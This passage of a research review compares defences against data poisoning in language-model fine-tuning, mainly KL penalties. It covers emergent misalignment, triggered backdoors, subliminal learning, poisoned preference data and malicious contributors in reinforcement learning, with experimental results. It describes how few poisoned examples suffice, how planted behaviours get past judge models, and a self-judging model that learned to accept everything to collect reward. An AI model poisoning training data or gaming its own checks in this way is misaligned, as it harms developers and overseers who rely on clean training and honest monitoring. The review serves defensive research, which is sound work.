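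Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently across random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced it, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. By contrast, Kaczér and colleagues cite work that consistently produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A defence that works on one model and dataset may therefore have little misalignment to prevent on another.

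### A KL penalty on four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues ran the most direct test of a KL penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful answers to legal, medical and security questions. Each dataset had 6,000 examples, and they trained on 5,400 of them for a single pass. Every example was bad, so α was 1 in the terms of the ten-contributor case. The reference was the original model.

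Each fine-tuned model answered eight open-ended questions in three formats, as a test of general misalignment. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Each model also answered 30 held-out questions from each dataset, as a test of the bad behaviour it was trained on, and these answers were scored in the same way. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, with λ = 0.1 for the penalty.

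| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | Trained-in, no penalty | Trained-in, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 25.69% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 8.73% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 35.77% |
| Security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 6.57% |

The penalty cut general misalignment by 90% to 92%, but cut the trained-in behaviour by only 31% to 62%. If the dataset came from an attacker, the trained-in behaviour would be the attack, and much of it remained. On programming questions, the penalised model wrote insecure code about a quarter of the time, compared with 3% for the original model and 15% for a model fine-tuned on good code.

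Each figure comes from a single training run. Kaczér and colleagues report general misalignment of both 2.21% and 2.96% for legal advice at λ = 0.1, so small differences between methods mean little. The larger model showed the same pattern. The penalty reduced its general misalignment from 40.83% to 5.83% after legal training and from 35.42% to 2.50% after medical training, but bad medical answers fell only from 64.33% to 37.67%.

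The penalty applied only to the fine-tuning examples, but it also protected the model's answers to unrelated questions. Emergent misalignment spreads to those questions through parameters that the fine-tuning examples also use, so limiting how much the model changes on those examples limits the spread. A backdoor poses the opposite problem because its bad behaviour appears only on triggered prompts.

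The penalty strength determined how much of each behaviour survived.

| λ | Code: general | Code: trained-in | Legal: general | Legal: trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.01% | 51.60% | 25.29% | 22.73% |
| 0.01 | 1.08% | 52.50% | 23.50% | 22.10% |
| 0.03 | 0.54% | 50.23% | 18.38% | 19.57% |
| 0.1 | 0.38% | 25.69% | 2.96% | 9.20% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 7.46% | 0.04% | 0.63% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 5.68% | 0.17% | 0.07% |

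With insecure code, a penalty with λ = 0.01 removed almost three quarters of the general misalignment and none of the trained-in behaviour. With legal advice, the same λ had little effect on either. The penalty can therefore reduce general misalignment without weakening everything the model learns, but how selective it is depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues tried to get a similar separation by varying the learning rate during training, but found no schedule that gave clearly less general misalignment for the same fit to the training data.

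At λ = 0.3, the penalty removed nearly all the harmful legal advice, both trained-in and general. A developer who knew that all the data were bad wouldn't need the penalty, because they could choose not to train on the data. With a mixed pool, a penalty this strong is useful only if the model can still learn from the honest examples.

### What the penalty stops a model from learning

To measure this drawback, Kaczér and colleagues also trained on harmless tasks with λ = 0.1. One task was simplifying arithmetic expressions. The ordinary version used the symbols' usual meanings, and three altered versions swapped them, so that, for example, a plus sign meant multiplication. The original model solved at most 1% of the altered problems.

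| Version | Before training | Trained, no penalty | Trained, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Altered, tier 1 | 0.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| Altered, tier 2 | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.0% |
| Altered, tier 3 | 0.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |

With the penalty, the model learned nothing on any altered version. A penalty strength that left a quarter of programming answers insecure completely prevented the model from learning a harmless skill.

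The penalty did no such damage when the task was answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model got no answers exactly right. Fine-tuning raised this to 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it. The difference between the tasks may come from how much probability the original model gave to the new answers. It almost always treats a plus sign as addition, so it gives the altered answers a tiny probability, and a model that learns them must diverge from it a lot. In Faroese, the original model may spread its probability over many answers, or may already give some to the right words, since the answers are copied from the passages. Kaczér and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave open how often the penalty would obstruct learning on realistic tasks.

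Another experiment used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a penalty of β = 0.1. With stronger penalties, it rose only to 78.3% at β = 0.3 and fell to 61.3% at β = 1. These are averages over three runs, each tested on 100 problems.

A moderate penalty may therefore do little to hinder learning from contributors who supply skills the original model mostly has. It hinders learning most from data that contradict the model's high-confidence predictions, including honest data that correct those predictions when they are wrong.

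### Activation distance and added safe data

Kaczér and colleagues compared the KL penalty with several other methods that act during training. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four harmful datasets. The last column is the percentage of incoherent answers to the general questions.

| Method | General misalignment | Trained-in behaviour | Incoherent |
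|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Activation distance (LDIFS) | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Steering with an "evil" vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| "Evil" instruction during training | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| 5% random safe data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% selected safe data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

LDIFS, the penalty on activation distance, may have had so little effect partly because it was too weak. Results barely changed as its strength rose from 0.01 to 1, the highest value Kaczér and colleagues tried. The model also learned the altered arithmetic about as well with LDIFS as with no penalty, so LDIFS doesn't seem to have constrained training much. A much larger value might have a different effect.

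Kaczér and colleagues judged that mixing in selected safe data worked best overall. For each answer in a public collection of harmless requests and answers, they compared how well an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned models predicted it. They preferred answers that the misaligned models predicted much worse, since training on these pushes hardest against misalignment. They also removed refusals, because including many of them made the model's answers to ordinary questions less coherent. None of the misaligned models had been trained on the dataset under test, so the method doesn't require examples of the particular harm.

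With the larger model, adding 5% of selected data left general misalignment at 7.89% after medical training, compared with 2.50% for the KL penalty. Adding 50% of selected data reduced misalignment to 0.42%.

Their ranking also depends on a goal that a developer with poisoned sources doesn't share. Kaczér and colleagues had in mind a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, and they wanted customers to be able to teach narrow behaviour, even somewhat undesirable behaviour, without damaging the rest of the model. They therefore counted it as a success when the trained-in behaviour survived, as it fully did with selected safe data. A developer facing a malicious contributor would count that as a failure. By that standard, the KL penalty did best of the methods in the table, with an average of 19.2%.

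The steering method adds a direction associated with malicious behaviour to the model's activations during training, so that training shifts its parameters less towards that behaviour. This method gave the lowest general misalignment. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, however, the same strength of steering reduced accuracy from 66.3% to 38.3%, while adding safe data did not reduce it. The other "evil" method instructs the model to be malicious during training and leaves the instruction out afterwards. It was less effective on the 7-billion-parameter model than on the larger one.

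### Removing the penalty

A developer may use the penalty in one round of fine-tuning and leave it out of the next, or release the model to others who fine-tune it further. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found that the KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but a minimal amount of further training without it was enough for the misalignment to generalise. This fits Soligo and colleagues' finding that general misalignment is the easier solution. The penalty blocks that solution, but it remains the easier one, so training can move towards it as soon as the penalty is removed.

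In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave a model a hidden preference for an animal, such as dragons, and had it write solutions to mathematics problems. They removed any solution that mentioned the animal or got the wrong answer. Copies of the original model fine-tuned on the remaining solutions still tended to pick up the preference, an effect known as subliminal learning. The paper's defence, liminal training, applies a KL penalty at full strength for the first of three passes over the data, then steadily reduces it to zero.

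Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of naming the animal as a favourite by an average of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for liminal training. Mathematics accuracy rose almost as much with liminal training (22.2 points) as with ordinary fine-tuning (23.0 points), although the gain for Llama-3-8B was 7.3 points smaller. In tests with three of the models, a penalty applied only in the first pass gave a better balance between learning and contamination than a constant penalty. Penalties that were applied only at the end, or that grew during training, did worse.

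Part of that advantage may come from how Yanagisawa and colleagues measured the preference. They averaged it over checkpoints throughout training instead of measuring only the finished model. A schedule that suppresses the preference early keeps it low at most checkpoints, even if it rises at the end, while a late penalty can't remove the high values at earlier checkpoints from the average. Their data also contained only a faint signal of the hidden preference in otherwise good solutions, whereas every example in the harmful datasets used by Soligo and colleagues trains the model towards harm, including after the penalty ends. A developer worried about openly harmful data therefore has little reason to relax the penalty before training finishes.

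The two sets of experiments also show that the same λ can have different effects in different settings, so a developer has to tune it for each one. Yanagisawa and colleagues started at λ = 1 and kept most of the gain in mathematics. For Kaczér and colleagues, λ = 0.1 was enough to block the altered arithmetic, and λ = 1 prevented nearly all learning from the harmful data. In the toy calculations for supervised training, λ = 0.1 still let the model give a new answer at least 69% of the time. Real training may stop well short of the exact minimum, and implementations can either sum the divergence over tokens or average it, which changes its weight in long answers. Yanagisawa and colleagues also used training text that the original model had written itself, so fitting it required less divergence.

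Stopping early is a simpler alternative. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that emergent misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the main task. In their medical experiments, early stopping prevented general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. Kaczér and colleagues did not include early stopping in their comparison, so it is unclear how much a KL penalty adds to it. Early stopping can't prevent the bad answers that the data teach directly, because the model learns those first.

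### Useful data mixed with harmful examples

A pool from ten contributors contains honest data as well as poison. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) tested defences on such mixtures. They first trained three models on 5,000 safe answers to produce aligned reference models. They then fine-tuned each one on 1,000 examples, some of which were harmful requests with harmful answers. The rest taught a useful task: judging whether a film review is positive, sorting news by topic, or solving mathematics problems. They trained for 20 passes and repeated each run with three seeds.

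To measure harm, they gave each model 700 new harmful requests and used a classifier to flag harmful responses. Of the seven existing defences they tested, three resemble a penalty for leaving the aligned model, though none of the seven is a plain KL penalty of fixed strength. Lisa alternates between the new data and safe data, and pulls the parameters back towards the aligned model. SafeGrad computes a second gradient from a KL term on safe data and removes the part of the task's gradient that conflicts with it. AsFT penalises the part of the parameter change that doesn't lie along the direction of the earlier safety training.

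Entesari and Fazlyab's own method replaces the penalty with a limit. For each safe example, it measures how much less likely the safe answer is under the model being trained than under the aligned model. This drop may exceed a set threshold for only a small share of examples, 5% in the main experiments. When an ordinary training step would break the limit, the method changes the step as little as possible to stay within it. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that the averages most penalties use can hide serious damage to a few examples, much as an average divergence can hide a rare trigger. But their limit would detect a trigger only if it occurred in the safe examples.

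The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model when half the training examples were harmful.

| Method | Film reviews: harmful | Film reviews: accuracy | Mathematics: harmful | Mathematics: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| No defence | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Lisa | 48.9% | 96.8% | 53.2% | 29.0% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
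| AsFT | 37.1% | 95.2% | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab's limit | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Film reviews are a poor test of how much these methods limit learning, because the aligned model could already classify 94% of them correctly. The trade-off between safety and learning is clearer in mathematics. AsFT kept the rate of harmful responses at its original level, but the model learned no mathematics. SafeGrad allowed most of the learning and prevented about half of the increase in harmful responses. Entesari and Fazlyab's limit prevented nearly all of the increase, but also most of the gain in mathematics.

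They also varied the harmful share, testing values below and above the 20% poison in the ten-contributor case. With mathematics as the useful task, the undefended model gave harmful responses to 51.0% of requests when 10% of the data were harmful, and to 60.5% when 25% were. SafeGrad reduced these figures to 41.8% and 46.1%, but lowered accuracy by about 7 points in each case. Even with 5% harmful data, or 50 examples, the undefended model responded harmfully to 47.0% of requests. The mathematics data may account for part of that rate, since the comparison has no run with only honest examples to rule this out.

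The reference was also questionable in two of the three models. After safety training, the share of responses flagged by the classifier rose from 55.3% to 78.6% for the Llama model and from 43.4% to 54.6% for the larger Qwen model. By this measure, a defence that perfectly preserved either aligned model would have preserved a worse model than the one the researchers started from. On Llama, their method ended between 77.6% and 79.4%, which is close to the reference but far from safe.

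### Pooling several sources with a penalty

These mixtures come closest to pooled training with one trusted reference, but they contain no triggers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes backdoors from general drift away from safe behaviour. In its tests, defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. A defence that limits drift therefore needs a separate test against backdoors.

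Narang and colleagues did keep the sources distinct. In a separate experiment from the one with users' requests, they built six sources of 1,762 examples each. Five contained bad medical advice and one contained good advice. All six also taught the model to end its answers with a joke, which stood in for a useful skill. The table gives counts out of 320 answers to medical questions and 320 to other questions.

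| Method | Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers elsewhere | Medical answers ending in a joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pooled training, no penalty | 28 | 8 | 280 |
| Average of six separately trained models | 43 | 19 | 268 |
| Agreement between the six models | 5 | 2 | 251 |
| New model trained on the agreed answers | 12 | 1 | 203 |

Averaging the parameters of the separate models did worse than pooling. Using a shared centre with a very weak squared penalty would produce roughly the same average, so that method may also do worse than pooling. Requiring all six models to agree removed most of the bad advice, even though five of the six sources contained it.

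Narang and colleagues also discuss pooled training with a KL penalty towards every source's model, but don't include it in their main comparisons. No one appears to have published an experiment that uses such a penalty when training on pooled data from several sources, some of them poisoned.

Their six-source pool would be a natural place to try it, although five of the six references would be bad, so the penalty would pull mostly towards the bad advice. A pool with two bad sources out of ten would be a fairer test. The existing experiments give some idea of what a clean reference can do in that case. Kaczér and colleagues trained only on harmful data, so adding honest answers to the same kinds of question should leave less of the trained-in behaviour than they found, though this wouldn't apply to a backdoor. There is no comparable evidence for poisoned references, and the calculations with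 geometric and arithmetic means have not been tested in a language model.

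## Experiments with poisoned preferences and rewards

Training on human judgements or rewards usually involves a reference model, so many poisoning experiments include some penalty for moving away from it. But researchers often keep the penalty's strength fixed, and the attack success rate at one strength doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

### How β affects preference poisoning

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of β in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, first released in 2024. They used DPO to train three open models of about 7 billion parameters on 42,537 comparisons between more and less harmful answers. The poisoned comparisons had a trigger in the prompt and favoured the harmful answer. With 4% or 5% of the data poisoned, lowering β made the backdoor in Llama 2 7B stronger. They show this only as curves for one model, so the result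 indicates the direction of the effect but doesn't give a reliable estimate of its size.

The DPO loss helps explain the direction. Each comparison pushes the model less as the model comes to favour the answer recorded as the winner. The push falls to a tenth of its starting value once the odds between the two answers have shifted by a factor of 19^(1/β). That factor is 19 at β = 1 and about 6 trillion at β = 0.1, so with a small β, poisoned comparisons still push the model after it has moved far from the reference.

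Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a few well-chosen poisoned comparisons could replace many random ones. In these runs β stayed at 0.1, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama's answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, the average rating was 3.43 with 4% of the data poisoned at random and 3.42 with a selected 0.5% poisoned (about 212 comparisons). The smaller attack was somewhat weaker on a second measure, which used a reward model trained on clean data, scoring 2.46 against 3.02. Selecting the comparisons required a copy of the model trained on the clean data. The best choices for Llama also hardly overlapped with those for the other two models, so a contributor who doesn't know which model the developer will train would find this attack hard to use.

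Without a trigger, the attack required much more poisoned data. In tests on Mistral 7B, even selected poisoned comparisons had to make up about 25% of the data to match the effect of poisoning 50% at random.

Theory since then supports the direction of the β result but leaves its size unclear. In the earlier label-flip example, a hundredfold increase in β only about doubled the number of labels an attacker had to flip. Later experiments suggest that the 212 comparisons may be a better guide than the 0.5% figure. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that when a model is trained on user feedback, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for other kinds of training. With 10,000 ordinary examples for every 100 poisoned ones, the model still chose a piece of fake financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared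 with 34% before the attack.

### Malicious contributors in reinforcement learning

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied reinforcement learning in which several parties share the work of writing answers. In most of their experiments, four parties, one of them malicious, each held a copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The parties exchanged answers to mathematics or programming problems, and the attacker wrote 25% of them. Each party scored all the answers with an automatic check of the final result and trained its own copy on them.

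The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. Every token in an answer gets the same weight, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones earn 0. If a group has 12 answers and only the attacker's three are correct, every token in those three gets a weight of 1.73, including any malicious text. If six of the nine honest answers are also correct, the weight falls to 0.58. This fits the finding that most of the attacks took longer to succeed on a better model with 3 billion parameters.

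The main runs had no KL penalty. Blagoev and colleagues trained for 100 rounds, repeated each experiment five times, and measured how often the honest parties' models reproduced the planted behaviour. They also tested two defences.

| Planted behaviour | No defence | Likelihood check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the reasoning | Almost 100% | Prevented | Prevented |
| Code that imports the attacker's library | Over 50% | Prevented | Prevented |
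| The claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% | Not prevented | Learned at first, then unlearned after about 50 rounds |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not prevented | Not prevented |

To test a KL penalty, they repeated the phrase attack with β = 0.01 and β = 0.1. They report that the penalty gave minimal protection and harmed learning when there was no attack. They varied its strength only over this range and only for this attack. They plot the attack rates but don't state the numbers.

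The exponential bound for reward training does not cover this experiment, because it assumes that the model learns from its own answers. Here the attacker wrote a quarter of the answers, and the training update treated them as the model's own. For those answers, the reward part of the update is the same as supervised training on the attacker's text, multiplied by the answer's weight. The model could therefore learn the planted phrase even though the phrase earned no extra reward, whereas training to the exact penalised optimum would not teach the model to add it to a correct answer. The weak protection is unsurprising, since penalties of 0.1 and 0.01 also did little to keep out a poisoned answer in the toy calculations for supervised training.

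The likelihood check worked better against the phrase. Before training, each party rejected any incoming answer containing a token that was not among the 50 most likely under its own model. The check failed against the false equation, probably because "5" is a plausible enough token after "2 + 2 =". It also failed against the long answers, which the attacker had generated with the model itself. The check works only when all the parties hold the same model.

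The judge was a separate model with 14 billion parameters, which read each answer and set its reward to zero if it found anything malicious or irrelevant. On a sample of attacks, it accepted 3.75% of the answers with the planted phrase and 1.54% of those with the false equation. It also rejected about a quarter of honest, high-quality solutions. When it didn't write out its criticism before deciding, it accepted 86% of the answers with the phrase. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, accepted 37% of them even though it wrote out its criticism, apparently because it concentrated on the mathematics. When the model in training acted as its own judge, it learned to accept everything, because it was rewarded for accepting high-scoring answers but not for catching malicious ones. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who design their answers to get past these defences.

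The effect of the malicious share also depended on how the parties divided the work. When they all answered the same prompts, the phrase attack failed if the malicious share was very low. In the equation attack, each party chose its own prompts and wrote every answer to them, as a contributor supplying a separate dataset would. Lowering the malicious share hardly reduced this attack's success, because no honest party answered the attacker's prompts.

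### Attack rates with a fixed reference

Hillel and colleagues studied a weaker attacker, an ordinary user who can only write prompts and rate the model's answers. They mostly trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model, with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer. KTO includes a reference model, and they set β to 0.1 throughout. In the main experiments, they poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples.

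| Planted content | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | 5% | 65% | Little or no effect |
| Fake financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | Not stated | 53% | 60% |

For the first two kinds of content, open-ended answers changed only with far more poison. When 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, 16% of open-ended answers contained the planted claims. Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code was easier to plant because the model already knew how to write it. They also trained the models for the open-ended tests at a lower learning rate and for three passes over the data instead of one, which may have contributed to the gap between the two tests.

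An attacker who could write the training answers directly, as a malicious data contributor can, did much better. With 10% of the data poisoned and the reference still in place, the model chose the false claim on 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers.

Hillel and colleagues repeated the user attack with DPO and reported rates of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. They describe this as comparable to KTO, but 11% is far below the 65% they found for the fictional animal. They did not vary the strength of the reference term in either method, so the difference is weak evidence of how much protection that term gives.

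Wu, Hong and colleagues also reported low attack rates for DPO in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026). They trained two models for one pass over a dataset of human preferences, with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and the planted behaviour was an unsolicited negative opinion of AI. The attack rate on new prompts rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. DPO always uses a reference model, but Wu and colleagues do not state β or report varying it.

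Wu and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning experiments, for which they describe no penalty, had attack rates of 82% to 100% with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned. These results don't show that the reference model accounts for the whole difference, because the supervised experiments used different models, tasks and planted behaviours, and each configuration was run only once. The single pass over the preference data may also have contributed. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, the harmfulness rating with 4% random poison rose from 2.45 after two passes to 3.43 after five.

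Wu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that DPO trains a model to prefer one answer to another without directly training it to produce the preferred one. Before training, Pythia gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than its alternative in 6.5% of the poisoned comparisons. After training it did so in 98.7%, and for Qwen the figure rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. A model can learn this preference without becoming more likely to write the poisoned answer. Suppose it gives the poisoned answer one time in a million and the alternative one time in 10,000. Training can reverse their order by making the alternative a thousand times rarer, while the poisoned answer stays as rare as before.

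### Label flips with and without a quadratic penalty

Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of preference training with and without an added penalty. They tested their trimming defence alone and with a quadratic penalty that pulls the parameters towards the reference. The defence removes the comparisons whose labels would have the largest effect if flipped. They used 160,000 comparisons of Reddit answers and a log-linear model with 384 features from a fixed text encoder. The attackers flipped 30% of the labels. DPO's β was 1 in every run, and the quadratic penalty, when used, had a strength of λ = 0.001.

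The table gives the KL divergence of each model's choices among 100 candidate answers from those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean data, so lower is better. In the "largest effect" attack, the attacker flipped exactly the labels that trimming removes. The targeted attack pushed the model in the opposite direction from where clean data would have taken it.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Largest effect | Targeted |
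|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Quadratic penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The penalty reduced the damage from the targeted attack by 55% but more than doubled the divergence under random flips. Random flips partly cancel, so there was less damage for the penalty to prevent. Trimming worked very well against the attack it was built for but slightly increased the damage from the targeted attack, where it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons, along with many honest ones. Adding trimming to the penalty reduced the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118.

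The targeted attack still did a lot of damage. Its target was the mirror image of the clean model on the other side of the reference model, 40.3 from the clean model, so the reference was about 20.2 from the clean model. The attacked model ended 30.7 from the clean model without either defence, and 21.2 from it with both trimming and the penalty. By this crude measure, the developer would have done slightly better to keep the reference model and not train at all.

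A stronger penalty might have helped more. The best result against the targeted attack, 0.103, came from WDPO, an existing method for handling changes in the data distribution. As Yang and colleagues implemented it, WDPO also penalises squared distance from the reference, with more weight on comparisons that the model fits badly. At the start of training, this penalty is about ten times as strong as their own. WDPO's final divergence was between 0.096 and 0.103 in all four conditions, so it was stable under attack, but it was the largest of any method when there was no attack.

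Some other defences did worse than ordinary DPO under the targeted attack. A correction that assumes labels flip at random had the lowest divergence against random flips, at 0.010, but reached 1.079 under the targeted attack, almost four times the divergence of ordinary DPO. A method that gives less weight to badly fitted comparisons reached 1.066. Once a model has learned from poisoned comparisons, it may fit the honest ones that contradict them badly. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that removing the comparisons with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned ones.

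How much the penalty helped depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on three datasets, with 6,000 training comparisons from each and a different divergence measure that used only two candidate answers.

| Dataset | Method | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | Ordinary DPO | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.076 | 0.110 |
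| Stanford Human Preferences | Quadratic penalty | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.043 |
| HH-RLHF | Ordinary DPO | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.083 | 0.120 |
| HH-RLHF | Quadratic penalty | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| UltraFeedback | Ordinary DPO | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.049 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | Quadratic penalty | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.032 |

The penalty at least doubled the divergence from the clean model when the poisoned share was 5%, but reduced it by 22% to 47% when the share was 20%, as in the ten-contributor case. A developer who doesn't know the poisoned share therefore can't tell in advance whether a penalty of this strength will bring the model closer to the clean one.

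The same pattern appeared in a neural network with eight hidden units, although the ranking used for trimming is not exact for this network. With 30% of the labels flipped, the penalty reduced the divergence from 0.213 to 0.141, and adding trimming reduced it to 0.115. With 5% flipped, the penalty again increased the divergence. None of these models generated text, and none of the attacks used a trigger.

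### Why the penalty looks weaker than in supervised fine-tuning

Kaczér and colleagues found that a KL penalty removed at least 90% of the general misalignment caused by harmful fine-tuning data. The results for preferences and rewards look much less encouraging, partly because of how researchers designed the experiments. Hillel and colleagues used a reference model in every preference run, as did Wu and colleagues, so we can't tell from their attack rates what would have happened without one. Only Pathmanathan and colleagues, Blagoev and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues varied a penalty's strength or compared training with and without it.

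Penalty strength probably explains some of the difference. Kaczér and colleagues suppressed the trained-in behaviour much better at λ = 0.3 than at 0.1, and Blagoev and colleagues tried nothing above 0.1. But a stronger penalty might not have been usable in the Blagoev setting, since the weaker ones already harmed learning. Their models at first wrote mostly incoherent answers, so the penalty pulled them towards a model that could not do the task. Kaczér and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model that was already fairly good at mathematics, and β = 0.1 did it little harm. A value of 0.1 also means something different in DPO, where the model can move very far from the reference before a comparison loses most of its effect on training.

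The choice of inputs on which to measure divergence explains less of the failures. The phrase attack affected ordinary prompts, including those used in training, so the KL penalty had no obvious gap in coverage there, yet it still failed. Yang and colleagues' quadratic penalty measures distance between parameters and doesn't depend on inputs. But in DPO, the loss compares the model with the reference only on the two answers in each recorded comparison. If a trigger appears only in poisoned comparisons, no unpoisoned comparison directly counteracts them on triggered prompts. This could have contributed to the backdoors that Pathmanathan and colleagues planted, but they did not test the effect separately.

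A more important difference is whether the training data teach the unwanted behaviour directly. The 90% reduction applied to behaviour that had spread to unrelated subjects. The same penalty was much less effective against the behaviour in the training data itself, which is the fairer comparison for a planted phrase, a false claim or a harmful answer to a trigger. Triggers do let an attacker poison less of the data, as the gap between 0.5% and 25% in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments suggests. But the KL penalty also hardly slowed the phrase attack, which had no trigger, so its weakness is not limited to backdoors.

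The same model can look safe or badly compromised depending on how success is measured. Wu and colleagues' Qwen model preferred the poisoned answer in 99.6% of the poisoned comparisons but showed the planted behaviour on only 7% of new prompts. Yang and colleagues' measure and theorem both count anything the penalty stops the model from learning as damage. Kaczér and colleagues measured harmful answers separately from learning. Their penalty also blocked some harmless learning, so it would have looked worse if they had combined the two as Yang and colleagues did.
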